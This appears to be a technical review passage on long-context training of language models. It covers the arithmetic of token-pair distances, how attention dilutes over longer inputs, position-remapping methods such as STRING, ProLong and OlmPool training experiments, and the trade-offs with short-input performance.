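The ZGCM Team complains that most competitive models are released with their parameters but not their long-context training schedule, which it lists among the "proprietary black boxes". Developers of closed models disclose even less. Liu and colleagues name GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the models whose training data and methods remain opaque. Calculating the share of pretraining spent on long sequences for any of them would require the number of tokens at each sequence length, and interpreting that share would also require the lengths of the documents.

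A model's stated context window doesn't show how much of its pretraining used long sequences. Llama 4 Scout's window is about 40 times its trained length, so models with million-token windows can have had very different amounts of long-sequence training. Prices don't show this either, because they reflect the cost of running a model much more than the cost of one stage of its training.

The models in the table are also an unrepresentative sample. Apart from Llama 3, they are small, and most were built by teams with limited compute. A large company with attention that needs less compute and access to licensed books could spend a far greater share of pretraining on long documents. V4-Flash shows that a developer can run almost all of pretraining at 64,000 tokens or more. The leading closed models of 2026 may therefore not follow Llama 3's schedule from 2024.

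## What theory predicts about distance and length

Llama 3.1 70B was trained on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, but its effective length on RULER is half that. Two arguments predict such a shortfall. The first is that training contains few examples of attending over long distances, so the model never learns to do it well. The second is that every extra token takes a little attention away from the evidence, however near the evidence is. Both can be true of the same model, but they call for different remedies.

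### How often a distance comes up in training

In a sequence of *L* tokens, every token except the first *i* has another token exactly *i* places before it, so a distance of *i* occurs *L* − *i* times. A sequence of *i* tokens or fewer contributes nothing. Adding up all the sequences *s* in the training data *C* gives the count that An and colleagues use:

$$f(i) = \sum_{s \in C} \max(|s| - i,\; 0)$$

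Three documents of 3, 5 and 10 tokens contain 0 + 1 + 6 = 7 pairs of tokens at distance 4 and none at distance 12. A single document of 18 tokens, the same amount of text, contains 14 pairs at distance 4 and 6 at distance 12.

A full sequence of length *L* has about *L*²/2 pairs of positions. Each distance *d* occurs *L* − *d* times, so about *L*²/8 pairs, or a quarter, are more than half the sequence's length apart. About *L*²/32, or a sixteenth, are more than three-quarters of the length apart.

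Sequences contain fewer distant token pairs than close ones, and in real text the imbalance is greater because many documents are short. An and colleagues cut SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens, into sequences of at most 2,048 tokens. Fewer than 20% of the token pairs were more than 1,024 tokens apart, and fewer than 5% were more than 1,536 apart.

### The count for Llama 3

Llama 3 405B trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192 tokens, then on another 800 billion in the long-context stage. Suppose, generously, that every sequence was a single document and that every sequence in the long-context stage had the full 131,072 tokens.

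A sequence of 8,192 tokens contains 4,192 pairs of tokens that are 4,000 apart, or 0.51 per token. Sequences of this length contain 7.6 trillion such pairs in total, and the long sequences add 0.8 trillion. Only the long sequences contain pairs that are 100,000 apart, with 0.24 per token, or 190 billion in total. The model therefore trains on about 45 times as many pairs that are 4,000 apart as pairs that are 100,000 apart. The table shows other distances.

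| Distance (tokens) | Pairs in training (trillions) | Compared with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 73 times |
| 4,000 | 8.3 | 44 times |
| 8,000 | 1.1 | 6 times |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 4 times |
| 50,000 | 0.49 | 2.6 times |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 130,000 | 0.007 | 0.03 times |

More realistic assumptions can raise or lower the ratio considerably. If Meta split the 800 billion tokens evenly among five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000, the ratio rises above 200. Short documents in the ordinary sequences would lower it. If only 14% of the tokens in those sequences came from documents that filled a sequence, as in the web collection DCLM, and the rest contributed nothing at a distance of 4,000 tokens, the ratio would be about 10.

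The number of times training covers a given distance falls most steeply around 8,192 tokens, yet Llama 3.1 70B still scores about 95% on RULER at 32,000. So a model doesn't need equal training at every distance, but it may need some minimum amount. In An and colleagues' pretraining runs, effective length grew in step with that number, which is some evidence for a minimum.

The argument is weakest in treating each distance as a separate skill. RoPE's slow arrows point in almost the same direction at 99,000 tokens as at 100,000, so practice at one distance should help at nearby distances. Distances beyond 8,192 tokens are also not rare when pooled. They make up about 40% of the pairs in Llama 3's pretraining under the generous assumptions, because a long sequence contains so many pairs.

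The argument is stronger if most of those pairs teach the model nothing. The next word usually depends on nearby text, so training seldom rewards a model for attending to something 100,000 tokens back. Real sequences also contain far fewer distant pairs than the generous count allows. But the argument depends on the number of useful pairs, which none of these studies has counted.

### Remedies for rare practice

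An and colleagues propose STRING, which needs no training, as an alternative to training more on long documents. It changes the position numbers while the model runs, so that distant tokens appear closer than they are. In a window of 128,000 tokens, a token 100,000 places back gets the rotation for a distance of about 57,000, which occurred more often in training. Tokens in the nearest third of the window keep their true distances.

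On RULER at 128,000 tokens, STRING raised Llama 3.1 70B from 66.6 to 81.7 and Qwen2 72B from 53.7 to 84.6, but Llama 3.1 8B gained only three points. The tokens in the window were the same before and after, so these gains show that the position numbers were part of the problem. They are weaker evidence that the cause was too little training at long distances. Qwen2 72B gained most, but it was trained only on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, so many of the substituted distances were also absent from its training.

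### How attention thins out

Suppose a question's attention score for the evidence is higher than its score for every other token by a margin *m*. Among *N* tokens, the softmax formula gives the evidence a weight of

$$w = \frac{e^{m}}{e^{m} + N - 1}$$

With a margin of 10, *e<sup>m</sup>* is about 22,026. The weight is therefore 22,026 / (22,026 + 7,999), or 0.73, among 8,000 tokens and 0.15 among 128,000.

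Solving the formula for *m* gives the margin needed for a given weight:

$$m = \ln(N - 1) + \ln\frac{w}{1 - w}$$

Only the first term depends on length, so each doubling of the input requires about 0.69 more margin.

| Tokens | Weight at a margin of 10 | Margin needed for a weight of 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 10.0 |
| 32,000 | 0.41 | 11.4 |
| 128,000 | 0.15 | 12.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 14.8 |

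Distance appears nowhere in this formula. Evidence just before the question loses as much weight as evidence 100,000 tokens back.

The argument assumes that the margin stays fixed as the input grows and that the other tokens all score about the same. Small changes in the margin have a large effect. If neutral text scored 15 below the evidence instead of 10, the evidence would keep 96% of the attention among 128,000 tokens. Adding ten lookalikes with the same score as the evidence would cut its share to 9%.

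### What researchers have proved

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that, when the number of layers and heads is fixed, changing a single input symbol changes the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the length of the input. If the right answer depends on one symbol, the model can still answer correctly, but its confidence must approach that of a coin toss as the input grows.

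Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, studied the very simple task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones starts with a one. They built a Transformer by hand that answered correctly on every string they tried, up to 1,000 symbols, although its confidence fell towards 50% as the strings got longer. The other symbols contributed exactly zero to the result, so the first symbol determined the answer however little attention it got.

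A trained model is unlikely to reach exact zeros, so Chiang and Cholak analysed a second model, in which the other symbols also contribute. Its answer is reliable only if the first symbol's margin exceeds ln(*n* − 1), the margin that gives it a weight of one half in the formula above. Below that, the combined contribution of the other symbols can outweigh the first symbol's. Consistent with this, the models they trained on short strings made mistakes on strings of 1,000 symbols, and those trained on strings of up to 10 did little better than guessing.

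Multiplying the attention scores by ln *n* fixed the problem, because the margin then grows with the input. The models then solved the long strings perfectly, whatever length they had trained on. In a small English-to-Vietnamese translation test, the same change raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 11.4 to 12.4 when the model trained on short sentences and translated long ones. It made no significant difference when training and test lengths matched.

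Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no attention weight over *n* tokens can exceed *e*<sup>δ</sup>/*n* (at the usual temperature of one). They also showed that such a δ exists for every head in an ordinary Transformer, because the vocabulary is finite and the layers are continuous functions, which keeps the vectors within a bounded region however long the input is. With enough tokens, every head must therefore spread its attention until no token has more than a tiny share.

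How many tokens is enough depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of code:

| Model | Average δ | Largest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.69 | 14.78 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.82 | 32.74 |

For a head with the average spread in Gemma 2B, *e*<sup>δ</sup> is about 296, so no token could get more than 0.23% of the attention among 128,000 tokens. But at the largest spread in that model, a single token could still get 95%, and the largest spread in Gemma 7B sets no practical limit at any current window size. The theorem rules out sharp attention as the context grows without bound, and it already constrains some heads, but it doesn't show that the heads a model uses to find evidence can no longer attend sharply.

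Their experiment with a one-head model is stronger evidence. The model learned to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16, and was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16. Its accuracy fell to 81.3% on sets of 256 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Larger sets also contain more items close to the maximum, so near-ties probably explain part of the drop.

### Random distractors

Real distractors don't all get the same score. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, treat their scores as independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The more draws there are, the higher the best one is likely to be, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. Their theorem puts a ceiling on accuracy:

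$$A_N \le a_0 + (1 - a_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma + \tau \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{N}$$

Here γ is the highest score the evidence can get, τ is the temperature of the softmax and ρ is the weight the evidence needs before the model can use it. If the evidence gets less weight than ρ, accuracy is at most *a*<sub>0</sub>. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *x*.

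If the evidence needs half the attention and the model always fails without it, the ceiling is simply the chance that all *N* distractors score below the evidence. Evidence that scores 4σ above the average distractor then has these ceilings:

- 99.7% with 100 distractors
- 78% with 8,000
- 2% with 128,000

Raising the evidence to about 4.6σ brings the last figure back to 78%. In general, the required margin grows like σ√(2 ln *N*), much more slowly than ln *N*.

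That margin is necessary but not sufficient, since it only guards against one distractor outscoring the evidence. The distractors together can still take most of the attention. With σ and τ both equal to one and 8,000 distractors, evidence at 4σ usually outscores every distractor but gets only about 0.4% of the attention. At a fixed temperature, the margin needed to keep the evidence's attention weight constant still grows like ln *N*.

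Ghaffari and colleagues checked their assumptions on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B with up to 100 distractor sentences. The scores weren't normally distributed, and with 100 sentences they weren't independent either. The average highest score with 100 sentences was still close to the predicted 3.04 standard deviations, at 3.02 for Gemma and 2.96 for Llama. With 50 sentences, however, Gemma's was 4.18, compared with a predicted 2.80. A hundred sentences is also far shorter than 128,000 tokens, so these results support the theory only modestly.

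They suggest reading *N* as the number of distractors that seriously compete with the evidence, which can be far smaller than the number of tokens. Removing distractors would therefore help. In the example, a search step that passes on 100 candidates instead of 8,000 would raise the ceiling from 78% to 99.7%, minus the share of cases in which the search discards the evidence.

### How much to sharpen attention

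In the example with a margin of 10, multiplying the attention scores by 1.28 would keep the weight at 0.73 as the input grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. YaRN multiplies them by about 1.6 for the same extension, which would raise the weight to 0.99.

In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the multiplier that sharpens attention, using an idealised layer in which all tokens are about equally similar to one another. If the multiplier grows too slowly with input length *n*, every token takes nearly the same average of the whole input. If it is too large, each token attends only to itself and the layer does nothing useful. The boundary between these outcomes grows like ln *n*. For independent, normally distributed scores, they derive √(ln *n*) instead.

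Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, treat keys as random points on a sphere and get a third answer, a power of *n*. They attribute the differences to how the competing scores are arranged. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, take a similar view, that the answer depends on how many competitors score close to the top one. When they varied the multiplier in Qwen-7B-Chat beyond its trained length, the model did best when the multiplier grew like the square of ln *n* or slightly faster. A small GPT model trained from scratch learned something closer to the square root. Probably no single formula suits every model.

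Sharpening also helps only if the evidence already has the top score. If a distractor scores higher, a larger multiplier gives the distractor more weight. Veličković and colleagues warn about this. It may be why their method, which adjusts the temperature to how spread out the attention is, raised accuracy only from 53.8% to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 items.

### Telling the two arguments apart

Making an input longer usually adds both distance and competing tokens, so it can't separate the effects of rare practice at long distances from those of attention thinning across more tokens. Researchers have to change either the distance or the number of competing tokens and hold the other fixed.

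| Change | Rare practice predicts | Thinning predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Add text before the evidence, so its distance from the question stays the same | No effect | Worse |
| Hide the filler from attention but keep the position numbers | Worse | No effect |
| Replace neutral filler with lookalikes of the same length | No effect | Worse |
| Change the position numbers and keep the text | An effect | No effect |

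A test related to the lookalike test needs no special set-up. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured how much attention small models left on the evidence, and this measure tracked the models' errors far better than length did.

Some of the results from finished models already lean one way. Thinning alone can't explain why most failures in An and colleagues' needle tests came from the first third of the input, because at a given length the evidence loses the same share wherever it is. Rare practice has trouble with *Lost in the Middle*, where models did well on evidence at the very start, the furthest point from the question. (Those inputs were only a few thousand tokens long, so distance may not have mattered yet.)

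The effect of wording suggests thinning rather than rare practice. When a question shares few words with the evidence, the evidence's margin is presumably smaller. A margin of 12 gives the evidence 95% of the attention among 8,000 tokens and 56% among 128,000, while a margin of 8 gives it 27% and then 2%. Chroma's needle tests showed a similar pattern, with accuracy falling more as the context grew when the question and evidence were less alike. Rare practice doesn't explain this difference, since the distances were the same.

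If training on longer sequences improved a model, the improvement would fit both the argument about distance and the argument about length. In Chiang and Cholak's experiments, models trained on longer strings also put more attention on the first symbol of a 1,000-symbol test string, so the training had widened the margin as well as giving the models practice at long distances. To attribute the improvement to practice, researchers would have to show that the model got better at using distant evidence but not nearby evidence in a context of the same length.

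## Experiments that vary how models are trained

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 differ in size, design, training text and schedule, so comparing their effective context lengths can't show which of these matters. Researchers can find out by training several models that are alike except for one choice. This is expensive, so they mostly train small models or stop training much earlier than a commercial developer would.

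### The same trillion tokens at two lengths

An and colleagues pretrained two models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on sequences of 2,048 tokens and the other on sequences of 4,096. Both models had the same design and trained on 1 trillion tokens of SlimPajama, with 4 million tokens per update. After every 10 billion tokens, the researchers measured each model's effective length with their four-number needle test, making the text 128 tokens longer at a time and running 500 tests at each length.

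Neither model could find the numbers until it had trained on about 50 billion tokens. Both reached an effective length of 1,024 tokens after roughly 300 billion. The model trained on longer sequences reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion, while the other needed about 1 trillion.

Counting pairs of tokens predicts a gap between the two models that widens with distance. If every sequence were full, training on 4,096-token sequences would give 1.2 times as many pairs 500 tokens apart, per token of training, as training on 2,048-token sequences, and 2.1 times as many pairs 1,400 tokens apart. An and colleagues plotted effective length against the number of training pairs at that distance, and the two models' curves lined up. Each model reached an effective length of 1,280 once it had trained on about 100 billion pairs 1,280 tokens apart.

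This is good evidence that something that grows with the pair count matters, but the experiment doesn't isolate distance. Training on longer sequences also exposed the model to up to twice as many competing tokens, so it may have learned to attend more sharply.

Training on sequences of 4,096 tokens took 32 days on 16 GPUs, compared with 28 days for sequences of 2,048. The model trained on longer sequences therefore reached an effective context length of 1,400 tokens in about 13 days, and the other in about 28. Attention is a small part of the computation at these lengths, so training on longer sequences took much less compute to reach the same effective length.

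The figure of 100 billion pairs comes from a small model copying six-digit numbers, so it may not hold for a large one. Llama 3 405B would exceed 100 billion pairs at distances up to about 115,000 tokens if its whole long-context stage used full-length sequences, and up to about 60,000 if Meta split the stage evenly among five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000. On RULER, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 have effective lengths of 32,000 and 64,000. These aren't far from the estimates, but that may well be luck, since many of Meta's long sequences presumably held short documents, which would lower both estimates.

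### How STRING reuses familiar distances

STRING is a method that changes position numbers while a model runs. In an ordinary sequence of nine tokens, the last token is 8 places from the first, 7 from the second, and so on down to 0 from itself. Suppose distances of 6 and above were too rare in training for the model to handle reliably.

1. Drop the distances 6, 7 and 8.
2. Subtract 3, the number of dropped distances, from every distance of 3 or more. The row 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 becomes 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0.
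3. Add a small constant to the shifted distances. Without it, the token three places back would seem to be at distance 0, and the model would confuse distant words with neighbouring ones.

For real models, An and colleagues set the shift to a third of the trained length and the constant to 128. In Llama 3.1, a token about 43,000 places back then appears to be 128 places back, and no token appears more than about 88,000 places away. Some tokens, such as those 1,000 and about 44,000 places back, appear equally far away, so the model has to tell them apart by their content. STRING changes only the positions of the queries, which leaves the key-value cache unchanged.

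Across seven open models with trained lengths from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, STRING raised the average score on the four-number test from 67.8% to 85.7%. The best of five other methods that need no training reached 73.1%. An and colleagues' own 2,048-token model went from 56.6% to 84.6%. This result is the most informative because the model's training data are known. The model had been trained on every distance STRING substituted, which isn't true of Qwen2 72B.

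With STRING, Llama 3.1 70B gets a passing score of 87.2 on RULER at 100,000 tokens, which raises its effective length from 64,000 to at least 100,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, STRING raises the score for tracing variables from 59.2 to 95.6, but the score for the word-counting tasks only from 39.8 to 50.0.

STRING raised the same model's average on InfiniteBench, a mixture of real and constructed tasks, from 45.3 to 56.9. About 70% of that gain came from one task, looking up a value in a long list of keys and values, where the score rose from 2.2 to 76.1. The other eight tasks gained about four points on average. STRING therefore seems to help mainly with exact lookup, and much less with summarizing or answering questions about novels.

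Scores on the needle test kept rising as the shift grew to half the trained length, though more slowly beyond a third. For this kind of task, a model apparently doesn't need to know how far away the distant text is.

### ProLong

Changing position numbers requires no training, but a developer can also train the model further. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) tested what that training should consist of. They started from Llama 3 8B, which has a window of 8,192 tokens, and trained many versions of it on 5 billion tokens each, in sequences of 64,000 tokens, changing one aspect of the training at a time. They then briefly trained each version on the same example conversations and scored it on six kinds of HELMET task, averaged over inputs of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

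| What varied | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE base | 29.1 (500,000, the original) | 54.6 (8 million) |
| Source of the long documents | 50.9 (web pages) | 54.6 (half books, half code) |
| Short text mixed in | 52.0 (the web collection DCLM) | 54.6 (a mixture of seven sources) |
| Document mask | 53.6 (off) | 54.6 (on) |

The RoPE base has a far larger effect than anything else in the table. A model trained on 5 billion tokens of well-chosen long text loses most of the benefit if its base is left unchanged. Even with a base of 4 million, close to the value given by a standard formula, the model scored only 48.7.

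The share of long documents also mattered, and the best mixture was 60% long documents and 40% ordinary short ones. With long documents alone, the model kept getting better at predicting the text of books but did worse on the tasks, so prediction scores alone were a poor guide to choosing the mixture. Gao and colleagues suspect that a model specialised in long documents is a poor starting point for learning to follow instructions.

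A high score on a needle test can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues reproduced an earlier training recipe whose developers had relied on needle tests and prediction scores. The resulting model found every needle but scored 23.1 on re-ranking, compared with 37.0 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Training on sequences longer than the test

Gao and colleagues trained a model on 20 billion tokens in sequences of 64,000 tokens, then continued with 4 billion more tokens in sequences of either 64,000 or 512,000. They tested both versions on inputs of 64,000 tokens.

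| Task | Continued at 64,000 | Continued at 512,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted facts | 95.0 | 98.5 |
| Passage questions | 56.4 | 56.9 |
| Re-ranking | 28.0 | 32.9 |
| Learning from examples | 78.8 | 79.2 |

The version trained on longer sequences did better on all four tasks, although two of the gains are half a point or less. Re-ranking improved by five points, but this score changes a lot during training. It had already risen from 22.8 to 28.0 in the run that stayed at 64,000.

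Gao and colleagues explain the benefit by counting pairs of distant tokens, much as An and colleagues do. Based on the proportions in their final recipe, the 512,000-token stage has about twice as many pairs 50,000 tokens apart as the previous stage. Only about a quarter of the tokens in the 512,000-token stage are in documents that long, because very long books are scarce.

Getting this benefit from longer sequences takes much more compute. Training on 20 billion tokens took 2,200 GPU hours with sequences of 64,000 tokens and 12,200 with sequences of 512,000. In 12,200 GPU hours, a developer could have trained on more than five times as many tokens at the shorter length, and Gao and colleagues say the longer length may not be the best use of compute.

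### Five percent of the budget

The final model, ProLong, was trained on 20 billion tokens at each length. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, it beat Llama 3.1 8B in every HELMET category except citations.

| HELMET category, 128,000 tokens | ProLong 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted facts | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Passage questions | 63.2 | 59.5 |
| Learning from examples | 86.5 | 83.9 |
| Re-ranking | 22.5 | 14.0 |
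| Book questions | 43.9 | 43.2 |
| Summaries | 29.2 | 27.0 |
| Citations | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Average | 49.4 | 46.5 |

ProLong's average is almost the same as Llama 3.1 70B's 49.7. Gao and colleagues point out that their 40 billion long-context tokens are only 5% of Meta's 800 billion. But Meta documents the 800 billion figure for the 405B model and gives none for the 8B model, so the real ratio is unknown.

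ProLong's results on other tests are weaker. HELMET guided the choice of recipe, which probably helped ProLong's score on that benchmark. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, ProLong scored 71.9, well below the 81.3 that Llama 3.1 8B scored in the same comparison. On NoCha, a model reads a recent novel and judges two contradictory claims about it. It must judge both correctly, so guessing gives 25%. For novels under 75,000 tokens, ProLong got 28.4% and Llama 3.1 8B got 17.3%. On longer novels, ProLong scored below chance. Neither model can really reason about a whole novel, even though ProLong was trained on a better mixture of text.

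There is some evidence that ProLong uses text beyond 128,000 tokens. Its score on book questions rose from 46.7 to 49.7 when it was given up to 512,000 tokens of each book instead of 128,000. Its summarization score barely improved, from 41.5 to 42.1.

The chip company Cerebras reports a similar result with even less training. It extended the context of Llama 3 8B by training it on about 10 billion tokens, in sequences of at most 32,000. The extended model matched Llama 3.1 8B on HELMET at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Cerebras ran this evaluation itself, and the longest inputs were only a quarter of Llama 3.1's context window.

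Gao and colleagues found that ordinary short conversations were enough for post-training, while Cerebras found that synthetic long examples helped. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the average fell from 55.7 to 54.1 when 1% of the tokens came from such examples, and to 43.3 when 50% did.

Gao and colleagues guess that long examples may make up for too little long text in the earlier stage. That would explain this, because the Cerebras model had only about 7 billion tokens of long text in that stage, compared with ProLong's 40 billion. Their other guess is that because their post-training data were small compared with Meta's, there was less short text to erode what the model had learned. Apertus 1.5 lost most of its RULER score after training on short examples, which fits the second guess only if it trained on many of them.

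### Twenty-six models with different designs

All of ProLong's versions inherited the design of Llama 3, as did much other research on extending models. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, tested whether the same recipe works on other designs. They pretrained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a set called OlmPool, which took about 170,000 GPU hours. Each model trained on 140 billion tokens and then on 10 billion more in sequences of 64,000. The data, their order, the learning rate and the tokenizer were the same throughout. The researchers varied four features, all of which appear in at least one of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families:

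- **Query-key normalisation** rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the model compares them. It keeps training stable, but it may also limit how far the evidence can outscore other tokens.
- **Grouped-query attention** lets several attention heads share the same keys and values, which shrinks the cache.
- **Sliding windows** restrict three of every four layers to the latest 4,096 tokens.
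- **Shorter pretraining sequences** have 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192.

The finished models scored from 29.9 to 56.4 on HELMET at 32,000 tokens. Six of them have the same random starting values and number of parameters, and use grouped-query attention as Llama 3 does, so they are the cleanest comparison in the set.

| Change from the Llama 3 design | 8K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 52.4 | 48.4 |
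| Pretraining at 4,096 tokens | 58.5 | 50.2 | 42.1 |
| Query-key normalisation | 59.4 | 51.4 | 42.4 |
| The same, with the layer's other normalisation moved after it | 58.2 | 48.5 | 39.6 |
| Sliding windows | 54.1 | 44.8 | 36.1 |
| The last two changes and pretraining at 4,096 tokens | 49.0 | 39.9 | 34.4 |

The first four models are within two points of one another at 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 they are up to nine points apart, and the unchanged design is clearly ahead. Pretraining at 4,096 tokens lowers the score at 64,000 by six points, even though both models were then trained on the same 10 billion tokens of long sequences. Small differences in this table could be due to chance, because models that differed only in their random starting values were about three points apart on average at 32,000 tokens, and 4.5 points apart in one case.

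Some features do much more harm together than separately. Sliding windows lower scores by about one point in a model without grouped-query attention, and by nine points on average in models with it. The number of these four features in a model accounts for 67% of the variation in HELMET scores. This count does better than a formula that weights each feature separately, which is surprising given how unequal the individual effects are.

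### What short tests miss

A developer has to choose the design before pretraining, years of chip time before the long-context stage shows whether the choice was a good one. Bertsch and colleagues checked whether anything measurable earlier would have warned them:

| Measure taken before the extension | Share of the variation in HELMET scores it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Average of 16 standard short tests | 17% |
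| Prediction error at the end of pretraining | 29% |
| HELMET itself at 8,000 tokens | 32% |
| Prediction error on a set of Wikipedia articles | 39% |

The last measure came from the best of eleven text samples, so part of its lead is probably luck. Prediction error during the extension was almost useless, at 6%. Error averaged over all tokens is a poor measure of error on the few that depend on text much earlier in the sequence.

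More long-context training didn't remove the differences between designs. Bertsch and colleagues extended three of the designs with 1 billion, 10 billion and 50 billion tokens. All three improved, but the worst design after 50 billion tokens still scored below the Llama 3 design after 1 billion. A 50-billion-token extension is 26% of the tokens those models trained on, a far larger share than in most published schedules.

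The researchers also pretrained two designs for up to 2 trillion tokens and extended their context length at four points along the way. The gap between the two stayed about the same from 140 billion tokens onwards. Extending with YaRN in two steps gave lower scores overall, but three designs still ranked in the same order.

Because of that stability, developers could pretrain a few small candidates briefly, extend each one and compare them before committing to a full run. This would cost a tiny fraction as much as the full run. Developers with large budgets may already do this, but they rarely publish such comparisons.

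Attention sinks seem to be part of the explanation. A head's attention weights normally sum to one, even when no token is relevant. In many models the spare weight falls on the first few tokens of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. OlmPool's models without query-key normalisation had stronger sinks, and models with stronger sinks did better on long inputs (sink strength accounts for 38% of the variation). The models with normalisation also put less attention on a planted sentence. The extra number in DeepSeek-V4's softmax gives spare weight another place to go, which may be one reason that design handles long inputs.

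### The cost to short inputs

Extending a model's context length can make it worse at tasks it already did well. Gao and colleagues measured this with five short-context tests. Raising Llama 3 8B's RoPE base without further training cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 44.7 to 40.1. After training on long documents with the earlier recipe's mixture, the score was 40.6.

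Their own mixture, which includes mathematical web pages and Wikipedia, raised it to 46.6. The average over the five tests was 65.5, compared with 66.0 for the original model. During the longer run, the average fell at first, recovered, fell again when the sequences grew to 512,000 tokens, and recovered again.

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* that the harm comes from long windows themselves and that better data won't remove it. They pretrained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of books, using seven window lengths from 512 to 32,768 tokens. For each model size, they kept the text, number of updates and starting weights the same across window lengths, and repeated the runs with three to five sets of starting weights.

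The tests used only short inputs. Accuracy on language-understanding exercises and multiple-choice questions peaked at a training window of about 2,048 tokens, and prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192. Performance fell steadily beyond those lengths at all four model sizes.

In a control experiment, the researchers filled the long windows with 512-token pieces of different books, so that distant text was no help. Performance then stayed the same at every window length, with neither the gain nor the later decline. The decline therefore depends on long stretches of connected text, not on window length alone.

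Uzunoglu and colleagues propose that training puts less pressure on a model to store information in its parameters when its context contains useful text. For example, if a character's name and profession appear 10,000 tokens earlier, the model can look them up instead of learning anything general about such characters. They prove that the minimum a model must store to reach a given accuracy never increases as its context window gets longer, because a model can always ignore the extra text and do what the model with the shorter window does. The theorem allows models with longer windows to store less, but doesn't show that training makes them do so.

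A simpler explanation of the pretraining results is that the model does badly on short tests because it rarely practises predicting from short texts. In a window of 32,768 tokens from a single book, only 1.6% of the tokens have fewer than 512 tokens before them. The control doesn't rule this out, because each of its windows contains 64 pieces of different books, and the model has no relevant context at the start of each piece. If this explanation is right, the solution is to mix in short documents, which are common in ordinary web data and which Gao and colleagues added on purpose.

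The best training window also depended on the test. Across five sets of tests, it was roughly 15 to 32 times the average length of the test inputs. This ratio is very rough, because it comes from five points and the window sizes tested doubled each time. If it held, the best training window for inputs of 4,000 tokens would be 60,000 to 128,000 tokens, so the result gives little reason to avoid long-context training for models that will read long documents.

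### Relying on what is in front of the model

A second set of experiments better supports the claim about stored knowledge. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to answer exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were about the right field. At test time, the documents supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or were missing.

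Compared with models trained on irrelevant documents, models trained with eight relevant documents did better when the test documents were helpful and followed misleading ones more often. The gap between the two conditions was 18 to 43 percentage points larger. When tested without documents, their accuracy was 1.7 to 6.3 points lower, a statistically significant drop for four of the five models.

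The researchers also tested whether the models trained with relevant documents did worse only because questions without documents were unfamiliar to them. They put eight irrelevant documents before each question, the format the comparison models had trained on, and the models trained with relevant documents still scored 3.7 to 7.5 points lower than the comparison models.

These comparisons are careful, but they concern relevance rather than length. The training examples were at most 1,024 tokens long, including documents. The effect also doesn't appear in every task. Small models that learned four invented tasks from worked examples relied more on the examples as their number grew for bitwise and string operations, but not for digit arithmetic and mostly not for a simple cipher.

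For post-training, Meta and others generate long examples by writing a question about one passage and attaching the whole document. A model trained on many of these may learn to answer as if the text always contains the answer and is always right. Adding some examples in which the document is wrong or has no answer would be an obvious remedy, though the study doesn't test one.

### Phi-3 and Olmo 3

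Finished models show the same decline. Microsoft released Phi-3 with windows of 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, and Olmo 3 has versions from before and after its window was extended from 8,000 to 65,000 tokens. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared the short and long versions on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The long version was significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons and ahead in one.

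The versions differ in more than window length. Phi-3's long versions have rescaled positions and extra post-training, and Olmo 3's have gone through another stage of pretraining on different text. Gao and colleagues found that rescaling positions alone can lower scores on short tests. Instella-MoE's mathematics score fell while it trained on long documents, then recovered after it trained on more mathematics and code in sequences of the same length, which suggests that the text caused the drop rather than the sequence length.

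Published models do lose some performance from long-context training, but much of the loss probably comes from the data developers use in the long-context stage. Some developers may also accept the loss, because users who need the 128,000-token version of Phi-3 can't use the shorter-context version.

### Budget, data or architecture

The experiments are small beside the training of a leading model.

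| | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Longest training sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 4,096 |
| OlmPool | 7 to 8 billion | 150 billion (2 trillion in one check) | 65,536 |
| Uzunoglu and colleagues | up to 750 million | 10 billion | 32,768 |
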